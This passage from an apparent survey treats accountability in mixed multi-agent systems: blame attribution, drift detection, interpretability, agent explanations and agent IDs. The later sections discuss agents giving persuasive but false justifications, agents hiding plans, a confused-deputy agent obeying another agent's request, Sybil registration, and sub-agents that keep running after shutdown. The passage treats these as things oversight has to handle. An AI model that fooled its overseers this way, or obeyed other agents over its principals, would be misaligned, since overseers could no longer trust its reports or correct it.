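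The Shapley formula comes closer to what people usually mean by causing something. But it requires the overseer to know whether the shortage would have occurred with any given set of agents absent, and a log of what did happen doesn't contain that. Alqithami proposes to approximate the formula by sampling 32 sets of agents per event, which reduces the number of cases but doesn't provide the missing answers. The algorithm and the theorems use the path formula. (Whether shares ought to add up to one at all is a separate dispute.)

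### Deciding when to raise an alarm

The detector follows one number for each norm, such as the queue for a shared resource, the inequality of rewards or the strongest statistical dependence between any two agents' actions. It looks for drift with a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. At each step it updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta),$$

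where $Z_t$ is the latest value, $\mu_0$ its normal average and $\delta$ a small allowance for noise. When $S_t$ reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and starts again from zero.

Total demand in the five steps traced earlier was 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 units. With a normal average of 9.5, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the detector's running sum is 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, which triggers the alarm at step 5. The detector tracks the site's total demand rather than any agent's conduct, so step 4 added 2 to the sum even though no agent broke the 4-unit norm in that step. This makes it useful for detecting harm that builds up from compliant behaviour.

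Not every measure suits a mixed population. Alqithami measures the inequality of rewards with the Gini index, which is 0 when every agent receives the same reward and approaches 1 when one agent receives everything. At the power site, this would mean comparing the pump's reward for a full tank with the van charger's savings on electricity, which have no common unit. The measure of dependence between actions is more suitable because it only requires detecting when an agent repeats an action, so it works even on hashes if the agents choose from a short list of actions.

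The threshold also adapts. In the algorithm, each alarm raises it and each step without an alarm lowers it slightly, so that alarms settle at a chosen frequency, 5% of steps across all norms. The theorem about false alarms reverses this rule, so a detector that raises no alarms keeps raising its threshold until it never goes off. The theorem therefore doesn't support the algorithm. The algorithm's own rule can't separate true alarms from false ones, so if the agents settle into a harmful habit, the alarms it causes slowly raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive to that habit.

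### What the simulations measured

Alqithami ran the framework in two games. In the resource-sharing game, agents request parts of a limited supply, and an agent breaks the norm when it receives at least a set fraction of the largest possible request. In the public-goods game, agents contribute to a common pot and break the norm by contributing less than a minimum. The 324 regimes combined the two games with 10, 50 or 100 agents, three penalty levels, three redistribution settings, full or partial observability, and a Byzantine share of 0%, 5% or 10%. Alqithami ran each regime with nine methods, ten random seeds and three repetitions, for a total of 87,480 runs of 2,000 steps each. Another 200 runs of the resource-sharing game used up to 500 agents. Computing time and network traffic grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

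In runs with Byzantine agents, the attack began at step 200. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and the middle half of the runs took between 39 and 177. Alarms took longer in small groups. In the public-goods game, the median was 48 steps with 100 agents and 77 with 10, and a quarter of the 10-agent runs took 686 steps or more. Elsewhere Alqithami cites a median of 9 steps as agreeing with the theory, but that figure doesn't match these results.

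A detection delay is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate from the same runs. A detector with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would raise its first alarm within 14 steps in half of all runs, even if no one attacked. The detector in these runs must have had a lower false alarm rate, since its median delay was 71 steps, but some of its alarms may still have been false.

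The framework's best result is in attribution. When 10% of agents were Byzantine, the agent it ranked most responsible was Byzantine 97% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. This figure counts only cases in which the framework produced a responsibility score, so it doesn't measure how often an overseer would identify the right agent overall.

The task may also have been easy. In both games the norm applies to each agent's own allocation or payment, so the culprit is the agent that took too much or paid too little. Counting each agent's violations might have found the Byzantine agents just as well, but Alqithami doesn't report that comparison. The framework's graph of influence would help more than counting in cases like the shortage above, where harm passes through several agents and the last one to act isn't the main cause, but the experiments don't isolate such cases.

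The simulations also don't test different kinds of agents together, since all the learners used variants of PPO and had the same form of reward within each game. The argument that the framework works with any learning algorithm because it uses only observable events is reasonable, but Alqithami didn't measure how accurately it attributes responsibility in a group like the pump, the cold store and the van charger. The simulations also left out digital signatures and distributed storage, so they don't show how well the log resists tampering. The results reported for the 2025 experiments, with 10 or 50 agents, include average reward and inequality but not the accuracy of attribution.

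### Computing blame from a model of the system

Other researchers calculate responsibility by comparing what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Alqithami mentions work by Chunyan Mu and Nir Oren, who added numerical measures of responsibility to a logic of what groups of agents can bring about. Mu and Najib (2026) take a related approach in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They describe two cars approaching a snowy junction, which crash if neither brakes. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

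Neither car brakes, and they collide. To measure responsibility, Mu and Najib hold some cars to what they did and let the others do their best to prevent the crash. The probability of a crash is 1 if both cars keep to their choices, 0.6 if only the first does, 0.2 if only the second does, and 0.12 if both brake. Averaging the difference each car makes gives

$$D_1 = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64,$$
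$$D_2 = \tfrac12(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.24.$$

The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes would probably have worked. The two figures add up to 0.88, since a risk of 0.12 would have remained whatever the cars did. A log of the accident would show that neither car braked. Alqithami's path formula would give both cars 0.5 because each has one direct path.

This method therefore accounts for differences in ability that the log does not record, but it requires the probability of every outcome under every combination of actions, as well as the cars' strategies. The power site has no model that gives these probabilities, and the van charger's vendor may be unable to describe the charger's strategy even if it wants to.

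Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that work towards a common reward. The total blame is the gap between the best reward the group could have earned and the reward its policies actually earn. They show that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly this gap, treats equal contributors equally and never lowers an agent's blame when its marginal contributions to the gap grow. But under the Shapley value, an agent can improve the group's result and receive more blame for doing so.

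For example, suppose the pump and the van charger earn 10 together if both follow a schedule, and 0 if only the pump follows it. If the pump runs at night instead, they earn 1 whatever the van charger does. At first the pump follows the schedule and the van charger doesn't. The gap between their reward and the best possible reward is 10, and the Shapley value assigns 0.5 of it to the pump and 9.5 to the van charger. The pump then switches to running at night, which raises the reward from 0 to 1. The gap shrinks to 9, but the pump's blame rises to 4.5, because the van charger can no longer raise the reward to 10 by following the schedule. A system that penalised agents in proportion to this score would discourage the pump from improving the reward when the van charger doesn't cooperate.

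Triantafyllou and colleagues compare this with other methods. One measures how much the group's reward would rise if a single agent improved its policy while the others kept theirs. This method never gives an agent more blame for improving the result, but the total blame it assigns to a group can exceed the inefficiency. They also propose a method that neither blames an agent more for improving the result nor assigns too much blame in total. It does this by assigning less blame overall, so it explains less of what went wrong.

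An overseer can read the cold store's policy from its code but can only estimate the van charger's from its behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent should never receive more blame merely because the overseer doesn't fully know the agents' policies. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. They achieve it by considering all the policies that fit the evidence. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were usually less robust to this uncertainty.

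The principle keeps the van charger from being blamed for its vendor's secrecy. It may also reward that secrecy, because poor evidence can only lower an agent's score. An overseer who adopts the principle would need another way to make vendors disclose what they know.

### Finding the decisive step among language-model agents

Researchers have tried to trace failures in groups of language-model agents from their long transcripts, without a mathematical model of the whole system. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, which reads the full transcript and identifies the agent and the earliest step at which an ideal action would have turned failure into success. The judge estimates what would have happened without actually replacing the action. Human annotators often disagree about which step was decisive, so their labels aren't a reliable standard for checking the judge's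 estimates.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) rebuilds a transcript as a layered graph of causes and then searches back through it. On Who&When, a public benchmark of failed runs, this method identified the responsible agent and step more accurately than eight other methods. As with Alqithami's graph, a causal link that the language model invents can carry through to the diagnosis. The method also looks for a single decisive error, and the paper leaves open whether it would work when several small deviations add up to a failure, which is what happens in the shortage at the power site.

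*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replaces judgement with an experiment. It goes back to a step, has the same agent choose again, lets the run continue and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. This provides evidence about cause, and the method passed tests on artificial cases where the true cause was known. The overseer needs a copy of the run that can be restarted and must be able to call the same model again.

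Even with that access, the method wouldn't work for every agent on the site. The overseer could resample the van charger's decision, and the pump's too if someone had saved the table it was using at the time. But the cold store's program always makes the same choice in the same situation, so resampling it would show no effect even if a badly chosen temperature setting had caused the shortage. To test the cold store, the overseer would have to replace its action with a different one, and someone would have to decide what it should have done instead.

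## Looking inside the agents and asking them for explanations

A log can show that the pump took 5 units during three shortages last week, but not whether it will do so again. Perhaps the pump was experimenting, as Q-learning agents sometimes do, and its owner could switch off experiments during shortages. Perhaps its table rates 5 units highest whenever the tank is low, and the owner would have to change the reward it learns from. Or a faulty sensor may have reported a low tank when the tank was full, and the owner would have to replace it. The meter readings would be the same in all three cases, but an overseer needs to know the cause to predict or correct what the pump does.

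### What an overseer can read in each agent

The overseer can read the pump's Q-table. Suppose the row for a low tank at noon gives a value of 6.1 for requesting 3 units, 7.4 for 4 and 7.2 for 5. If the pump requested 5 instead of 4, it was experimenting. This check again works only if someone saved the table in use at that step. Each entry is also a single forecast of total reward, so the overseer can't tell from it which future rewards the pump expects.

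The cold store's program is easier. At 6 degrees above the set point it requests 5 units because the code caps the request there, and no further reason exists inside the machine. (Why somebody chose that set point is a question for the maintainer.)

If the owner replaced the pump's table with a neural network, an engineer could read its activations, the numbers the network computes between observation and action. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network can spread one concept over many activations and use one activation for many concepts. The van charger's language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. This text is the easiest of these records to read, but it is weak evidence of how the model chose its action, because the text and the action are both outputs and may come from different computations.

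*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for methods that explain a trained network without changing its design or extracting a simpler model from it. Some of these methods measure which inputs matter, some look for examples that strongly activate part of the network, and others alter its internal representations or trace the circuits that carry out a computation. They need very different kinds of access to the agent, such as queries, logits or gradients. A query gives the agent an input and returns its action. Logits are the raw scores a network assigns to its possible outputs. Gradients measure how much an output changes when an input or weight changes slightly.

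| Method | Access it needs | Where it could work on the power site |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation in words | Queries | Van charger |
| Changing an input and watching the action | Queries in chosen situations | All three agents |
| Changing an input and watching the scores of all actions | Queries and logits, or a table of scores | Pump; van charger if the vendor returns logits |
| Distilling a policy into a decision tree, weighted by the cost of mistakes | Queries in many situations and a value for every action | Pump |
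| Finding important inputs from gradients | Gradients, which usually require the weights | Van charger, with the vendor's help |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Activations, which usually require the weights | Van charger, with the vendor's help |
| Tracing circuits | Weights and the ability to alter activations | Van charger, with the vendor's help |
| Training on named concepts | Control of the agent's training | A pump with a neural network |

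The same method can be applied to two agents and still give results that can't be compared. The cold store's request depends only on temperature, but it changes only at whole degrees. Between those points the gradient is zero, so a gradient method would rate temperature as irrelevant. Raising the temperature by a full degree would show that it matters, unless the request has already reached its cap.

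Poupart and colleagues prefer direct methods partly because extracting simpler models is resource-intensive and scales poorly. They suggest using direct methods to group agents with similar internal representations, to find which parts of a message influence the agent receiving it, and to steer a group towards cooperation. They report no experiments on these proposals, and they assume that every agent is a deep neural network. An overseer of a mixed population would need to translate agents built as tables, programs and networks into some common form.

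### Turning policies into decision trees

One candidate is the decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The cold store has only six possible requests, so a tree with three levels of questions can represent its rule exactly.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extract trees from groups of neural networks. They build on a single-agent method called VIPER, which works in rounds:

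1. The latest tree controls the agent, and the program records the situations it meets.
2. The program asks the original network what it would do in each of them.
3. It adds the answers to a growing dataset and draws a sample that favours situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample. After the last round it keeps the tree that performed best.

The weight of a situation $s$ in the third step is

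$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network's policy should earn from there and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the agent first takes action $a$. When the pump's tank is nearly full, all requests are about equally good and the weight is close to zero. When it is nearly empty, the worst request costs a lot. Without such weights, a tree could agree with the network in 950 of 1,000 steps and still be wrong in all 50 steps when power was short.

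Applying VIPER to each agent separately treats the other agents as part of the environment, and the resulting trees may not work well together. MAVIPER grows a team's trees jointly, adding one level to each in turn. While building one agent's tree, it predicts which actions the other agents' finished trees will select, and discards training examples in which too few of the trees would select the correct action.

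Milani and colleagues tested this in three small simulated games. In one, two defenders guard two targets against an adversary that doesn't know which is real. In another, three agents try to cover three targets without colliding, and in the last, two predators chase two faster prey. The trees had at most six levels. When a single agent switched from its network to a six-level MAVIPER tree, its team kept on average more than 75% of its original performance in every game. The advantage of joint training was clearer in tests of coordination. Against a range of opponents, defenders using four-level trees succeeded in about 77% of episodes when MAVIPER trained the trees jointly and 33% when the trees were trained separately. The MAVIPER trees also showed how the defenders divided the work, since each relied mostly on the position of a different target.

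Every network in these tests came from the same learning algorithm, MADDPG, so the results don't show that trees make different kinds of learner comparable. Milani and colleagues also scored the trees on how well they played, because they intend to replace the networks with them. A tree can match a network's score while acting differently. If the pump's owner replaces its network with a tree, the tree describes exactly what the pump does. But a tree can only predict what the van charger does if its language model stays in control, and building one with this method would require values for each action, which a language model doesn't normally supply.

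### Training agents on named concepts

Developers who control training can instead make a network base its decisions on concepts that people have chosen. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes policies that first estimate these concepts and then use them to choose an action. In a game of tag, an expert might choose the location of the nearest enemy or the other team's strategy as concepts. The expert supplies the true values during training and can correct a wrong estimate at run time to produce the right action. A network in the pump might estimate whether the tank will run dry within three steps and whether the site is short of power. If it missed a power shortage, an operator could correct that value without retraining the network.

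Named concepts can also show how agents depend on one another. This is a main theme of Grupen's thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers interpretability, fairness and robustness in groups of learning agents. In its chapter on concepts, Grupen trains policies with a "concept bottleneck", a layer of human-readable estimates from which the agent chooses its action. He then overrides selected estimates and measures how much performance falls.

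In cooperative tasks, overriding agents' estimates separated teams that coordinated from teams whose members worked independently. Members of coordinating teams relied heavily on their estimates of which way a teammate was facing. Overriding an agent's estimates about itself also exposed lazy agents, which leave the work to their teammates. In a capture-the-flag game, one red agent performed worse only when Grupen disturbed its estimates of its own flag and the attacking blue agent, which identified it as a defender. The other red agent depended on its estimates of both flags and both opponents, which identified it as the attacker.

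Overriding an estimate gives better evidence than observing that the estimate and the action are correlated, because it tests whether the estimate affects the action. But somebody has to choose the concepts and build them into the policy before training, so the overseer can't add the method to a model it only rents. An estimate's exact value may also carry information beyond the concept it stands for, a problem known as concept leakage. Grupen's concept-based agents all learned with a form of PPO.

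Another chapter of the thesis measures coordination without opening the networks at all. Three pursuers chase an evader and can influence one another only through their positions. Grupen calculates the mutual information between one pursuer's action $a_i$ at one step and another's action $a_j$ at the next:

$$I(A_i; A_j) = \sum_{a_i, a_j} P(a_i, a_j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a_i, a_j)}{P(a_i)\,P(a_j)}.$$

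The result is zero if the actions are independent. Pursuers that had learned to work as a team and could catch an evader moving at twice their speed reached up to 0.375 bits per step. The strategies Grupen compared them with reached at most 0.15 bits. If each action were a choice between two equally likely options, these figures would correspond to predicting the second agent's choice correctly about 84% and 72% of the time.

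This measure needs only a record of actions, as does the measure of dependence in Alqithami's detector, so it suits a mixed population. It can mistake a common cause for influence, as the Granger test can. Here the common cause would be the evader, which all the pursuers react to. Grupen's comparison included pursuers that ignored their teammates, which helps to rule this out, but the power site has no such comparison.

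### Finding features that several models share

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody named in advance. Such a program takes the activations $x$ at one layer of a model and rebuilds them from a small number of entries in a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in I} a_i\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is entry $i$'s direction in activation space, $a_i$ is how strongly the entry is active, and $I$ is the short list of entries selected for this input. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Researchers then describe an entry based on the inputs that activate it most strongly, for example as "legal language" or "expressions of praise".

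Each model normally gets its own dictionary, and entry 500 in one is unrelated to entry 500 in another. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training a common set of concepts across vision models with different architectures. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) do this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but all four use the same numbered entries.

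The models divide text differently, so Ognev and colleagues first line up passages that decode to the same words. In half of the training steps, they choose which 128 dictionary entries to use by combining scores from all four models, scaled so that a model with large activations can't dominate. In the other half, they use one randomly chosen model's scores to choose the entries for all four. This lets an overseer later apply the dictionary to one model without running the others.

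The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues could also add a model later without changing the dictionary. When they left one of the four models out of the original training and then added it, the dictionary explained about 97 to 98% as much variance as one built for that model alone. Adding a newer Qwen model with a partly different architecture worked similarly. An overseer could therefore write a set of descriptions once and reuse it as new models arrive.

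The descriptions cover much less of the dictionary. Only 17.2% of the shared descriptions identified their entry clearly in at least one model. Those that did carried over well, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across the four models. But they scored only 0.21 on faithfulness, which measures whether an entry affects the model's output as its description implies. Faithfulness also correlated weakly between models, at 0.37, compared with 0.93 for clarity. So an entry can respond to the same topic in two models but affect their output differently. An overseer could use it to recognise the topic, but should be wary of concluding that both models acted for the same reason.

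*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) goes further for vision models by giving each shared concept a single direction instead of one per model. Zhu and Luo first project every model's activations into a space of the same size, then train a gate that sends each entry towards a shared dictionary or towards private dictionaries for the individual models. Their main experiment used ImageNet photographs and three vision models trained with different methods, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and the full system explained 60%.

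Zhu and Luo call the reconstruction accurate, and it does show that the models have much in common. But 40% of the variation remains unexplained even with the private dictionaries, and that 40% could include what matters for oversight. They also applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, a model it was not trained on, and explained about half of the variance.

Neither experiment included an agent that acts in an environment, or a mixture of agents like the one on the power site. The pump's table and the cold store's program have no activations to decompose. Shared dictionaries are more promising for a company that runs several language models and holds their weights. If the van charger's vendor kept its weights private, it could train the encoder itself and publish which dictionary entries were active, but the overseer would have to trust the vendor's report.

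### Explanations for different observers

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who receives it. Woodgate and colleagues define transparency and interpretability in terms that apply to both people and machines. They define an explanation as a communication from one party to another that is meant to make something understandable. It is useful if it is truthful and makes its subject more interpretable to the recipient. They propose measuring this by comparing what the recipient infers with and without the explanation.

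They organise the subject along four dimensions. The epistemic dimension concerns whether the observer is inside or outside the system, and whether it looks at single interactions or the whole. The functional dimension concerns how the system and its agents make decisions. The social dimension covers who is observing whom, including groups, and the temporal dimension covers how understanding has to change as the agents do. Researchers in explainable AI tend to imagine one person asking one model about one decision, and the four dimensions correct this. The maintainer of the cold store may want the line of code that produced a request, while the pump's controller could use only a number in a fixed format.

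Their treatment of groups helps explain the shortage in which three compliant agents each ask for 4 units. A jointly acting group, such as a committee, forms a common intention, and an explanation can refer to it. Members of an aggregate group share only a label and act separately, so an explanation has to trace the history that led each of them to act. The agents on the power site are an aggregate group, so unless there is evidence that they coordinated, only their three separate histories can explain the combined request for 12 units.

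Sharing more information can also make things worse. Woodgate and colleagues cite a traffic model in which every driver in a queue learns of an extra road, and so many switch to it that everyone's delay grows. If the van charger announced its reasons for charging at noon, the pump's owner might program the pump to draw power at eleven. Sending explanations only to the overseer would avoid this, but it would make them harder for the other owners to challenge.

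### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren want agents to answer for their own conduct and to question others. Their example is a fictional earthquake response in which several countries send robots and drones that work under a human operator.

A supply robot reroutes to let a rescue robot through, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map and arrives hours late, while the wounded get worse. The operator asks the supply robot why it didn't take the direct route. It replies that the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent mission. The operator then asks why the supply robot didn't request a new aerial map. Its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour, orders more frequent mapping and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies.

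The next day a mapping drone crashes in the cold. An inquiry finds that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country, and the operator adds a temperature correction to every drone. Later, several drones fail because the operator had postponed maintenance to make time for the extra mapping. The operator has to answer to a supervisor, who finds that nobody consulted a maintenance technician. The scenario is useful because agents of different origins fail for different reasons, and the human operator is as answerable as the machines. Cranefield and Oren note that adding the temperature correction to every drone may have burdened some that didn't need it.

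To take part in such an exchange, an agent must plan knowing that somebody may question it, and must decide what to record. When questioned, it must select the relevant part of the record at a level of detail the questioner can use, then handle follow-up questions, including "why" and "what if". An overseeing agent must judge whether an inquiry is worthwhile, whether an answer is sound and which remedy would help. Cranefield and Oren present these as research problems and sketch approaches to some of them, but do not build such an agent. Their proposal goes beyond the fixed reply templates of Baldoni and colleagues.

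"What if" questions work well for a mixed population of agents because an overseer can answer them by running each agent's policy on a changed input. The overseer can look up what the pump would have requested with the tank 60% full, run the cold store's program at a temperature one degree lower, and give the van charger a schedule with one van fewer. Each answer is an action, so the pump doesn't have to explain itself in words. The overseer still needs the pump's saved table and has to query the language model repeatedly.

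### Whether the explanation is true

In the earthquake story, the operator believes what the robots say. A real operator could check the age of the map against a log, but a claim about why a robot chose its route is harder to check. Cranefield and Oren list the soundness of accounts among the abilities a future testbed should measure. They suggest that language models might advise on accountability, but add that researchers would have to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that sound confident.

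Suppose the van charger took 6 units during a shortage, and its explanation is that three vans had to leave at five in the morning. If that was the reason, later departures should lower its request. The overseer can test this by giving the model the same situation 20 times with the departures moved to nine. If it still requests 6 units in 18 of the runs, early departures can't have been the main reason. If it usually requests 3, the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A false explanation can still predict well when the true cause occurs alongside the stated one. For instance, the model might be copying an example in its instructions that also mentions early vans.

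Reading the agents' internals doesn't remove the problem. Poupart and colleagues warn that maps of important inputs, counterfactual explanations and other direct methods have known shortcomings and can make people think they understand a model when they don't. Researchers usually have no true explanation to compare these explanations with, and the measures they use instead often predict little. Ognev and colleagues provide some quantitative evidence for this warning. When they strengthened the same shared entry in all four language models, each model's output shifted towards the same concept. But entries that detected particular words never steered the output, however well their descriptions fitted the text that activated them.

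Written reasoning may become less helpful as models advance, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. Agents whose goals conflict may also hide their plans or act so that others misread them, as Woodgate and colleagues point out. A vendor that pays for every unjustified draw has a reason to train its model to produce justifications that overseers accept. If overseers judge those justifications only by how convincing they sound, that training will succeed even if the justifications are false.

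## Giving every agent an identity, an accountable owner and a readable record

An overseer who can't verify what an agent says about itself can still question whoever deployed it. Much of the writing on governing language-model agents starts from this idea. Agents from different firms may differ in any way, provided that an overseer can trace each one to a person or organisation accountable for it.

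In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for shared systems outside the agents, because training an agent to follow instructions doesn't settle how it and a stranger's agent will deal with each other. They compare this training to driver training, which tries to improve each driver. They compare the shared systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect every driver, and to number plates, which connect each car to a registered person. One system they propose is identity binding, which means checking the legal identity of a person or firm and linking it to an agent or its actions.

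On the power site, this would require the pump, the cold store and the van charger to each have a registered owner, but no owner would have to reveal an algorithm.

### Telling one agent from another

A model's name isn't enough to identify an agent, because thousands of customers may run the van charger's model with different instructions and tools. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore attaches IDs to instances. An instance is roughly one user's continuing session with a system, including the session's history. If the delivery company runs two copies of the van charger and an attacker slips hidden instructions into one, the company needs to shut down only that copy.

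*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) puts the requirement formally. An attribute $f$ identifies agents uniquely within a domain if

$$f(x_1) \neq f(x_2) \quad \text{for all distinct agents } x_1, x_2.$$

A hash of the model cannot identify a single agent, because every copy of a release has the same hash. It is only a partial identifier, which narrows the search to a group of agents.

*IDs for AI Systems* defines an ID as an identifier and a set of attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer, the firm that runs a system for its users, start with three attributes: documentation of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to any instances that created this instance or that it created. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and the system part changes whenever the underlying model does. This rule works as badly as a fingerprint check for a pump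 that keeps learning, because the pump's model keeps changing, but the instance part could stay the same for as long as the device is in service.

A party that receives an ID also has to know that it is genuine. Encrypted connections protect against someone altering the ID in transit, and digital signatures protect against someone forging one in the author's name. Someone could also copy a real ID onto a different agent. Protecting against that requires a verifiable link between the ID and the agent's outputs, which existing standards for recording where digital content came from could supply.

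These measures don't guarantee that the attributes are true. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. An analysis by Edelman indicated that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

An agent's ID is also of limited use unless it can be traced to a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. If the power site rationed electricity per agent, an owner could get a larger share by registering more agents. Security researchers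 call this use of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But stored names can leak, and the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, so Chan and colleagues don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents.

IDs may also help less than expected. In one hypothetical case from *IDs for AI Systems*, an agent creates sub-agents with several deployers and has them make scam calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to the original agent, the police can find the user behind it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time. A fraudster could also avoid IDs by running the agents without a deployer, unless the telephone company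 refused to connect calls without IDs.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

Tracing an agent to its owner doesn't show whether the owner authorised what it did, which is harder to establish when agents delegate tasks. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions a task needs, and never more than it has itself. They also want agents to check authority again at every privileged action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone approved it.

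Suppose the van charger has no permission to change the cold store's set point, but an agent in the site controller does. The van charger asks that agent to raise the set point by two degrees, which frees power for the vans. Language models tend to treat incoming instructions as legitimate, so the controller's agent complies. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. A log that lists only actions and permissions would not reveal the breach, because the controller's agent was allowed to change the set point. To find the breach, an overseer needs to know on whose behalf the agent acted.

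Authority can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, during which the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

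If the delivery company shuts down the van charger, any sub-agents it started may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues propose that an agent pass a shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that every sub-agent also have a time limit. The time limit stops the sub-agents if the first agent crashes before it can send the signal.

### One task, three firms and a lost link

Suppose the delivery company hires a scheduling firm to plan its charging, and the scheduling firm relies on a hardware firm to operate the chargers. The van charger sends a request for the vans to be ready by five in the morning, with a field called "limit" set to 4, meaning 4 units in total during a shortage. The scheduling firm's agent starts a sub-agent, which copies the field into an order to the hardware firm's agent. That agent treats the limit as 4 units per charger. During a shortage, it runs two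 chargers at 3 units each, and the site's meter records 6 units.

| Firm | What its log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | A request with a limit of 4, and a reply accepting it | Everything that happened after the reply |
| Scheduling firm | The request, the start of a sub-agent, and an order sent from an account that all its sub-agents share | Which sub-agent sent the order, and for which customer |
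| Hardware firm | An order with a limit of 4, and two chargers set to 3 units each | Whose request led to the order, and what the limit meant |

The overseer starts from the meter and goes to the hardware firm, which can show that it followed the order as it understood it. The order came from the scheduling firm's shared account. If that account sent 40 orders in the same hour, the scheduling firm can't tell which customer's request produced this one, so the overseer can't trace it any further. Each firm's log is accurate and seems to show that the firm wasn't at fault.

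Firms already use credentials such as OAuth tokens, which let software act for an account at an online service, but each token identifies the caller only to that service. As Chan and colleagues explain in the infrastructure paper, firms can't use it to track an agent from one firm to the next or to connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

The firms could restore the link if every message carried a task number, the sender's ID and the ID of the agent that created the sender. The overseer could then work back from the chargers to the van charger's request and see that the two ends read "limit" differently. Reid and colleagues add a shared log in which tampering shows, and have each firm sign the records of its own agents. A signature doesn't prove that an event happened, but it commits the firm to one version of it. They also recommend that firms agree on what important terms mean,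 which would have prevented this error. (Whether one of the three firms should bear the whole responsibility is a separate question.)

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool. The scheduling firm's deployer would therefore hold the best evidence of what its sub-agent did. But some deployers promise business customers that they will keep no logs, because the customers want to protect their secrets, so an investigator may find that this evidence was never recorded.

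Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed records for riskier activities and setting different levels of access to them. A regulator might normally see summary statistics, and get records that identify a user only after showing a compelling need. The same arrangement could suit competing firms, which have good reason to hide their prices and customers from one another.

How much of this is feasible depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems controlled by one organisation, systems run by several organisations under an agreement, and open environments where agents interact with unknown parties. Within one organisation, the technology for linking agents to owners already exists. Under an agreement, members can require compatible IDs and logs, though products from different vendors may not work together. In open environments, nobody has the authority to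 issue identities to everyone. Reid and colleagues would like an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted websites normal, but none exists for agents.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Firms that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People must also be able to oversee the systems effectively, including by interrupting them.

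The Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An ordinary customer-service agent mainly has to make clear that it is a machine, though it can become high-risk if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the van charger as long as it wasn't a safety component of the electricity supply.

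Those duties don't yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028.

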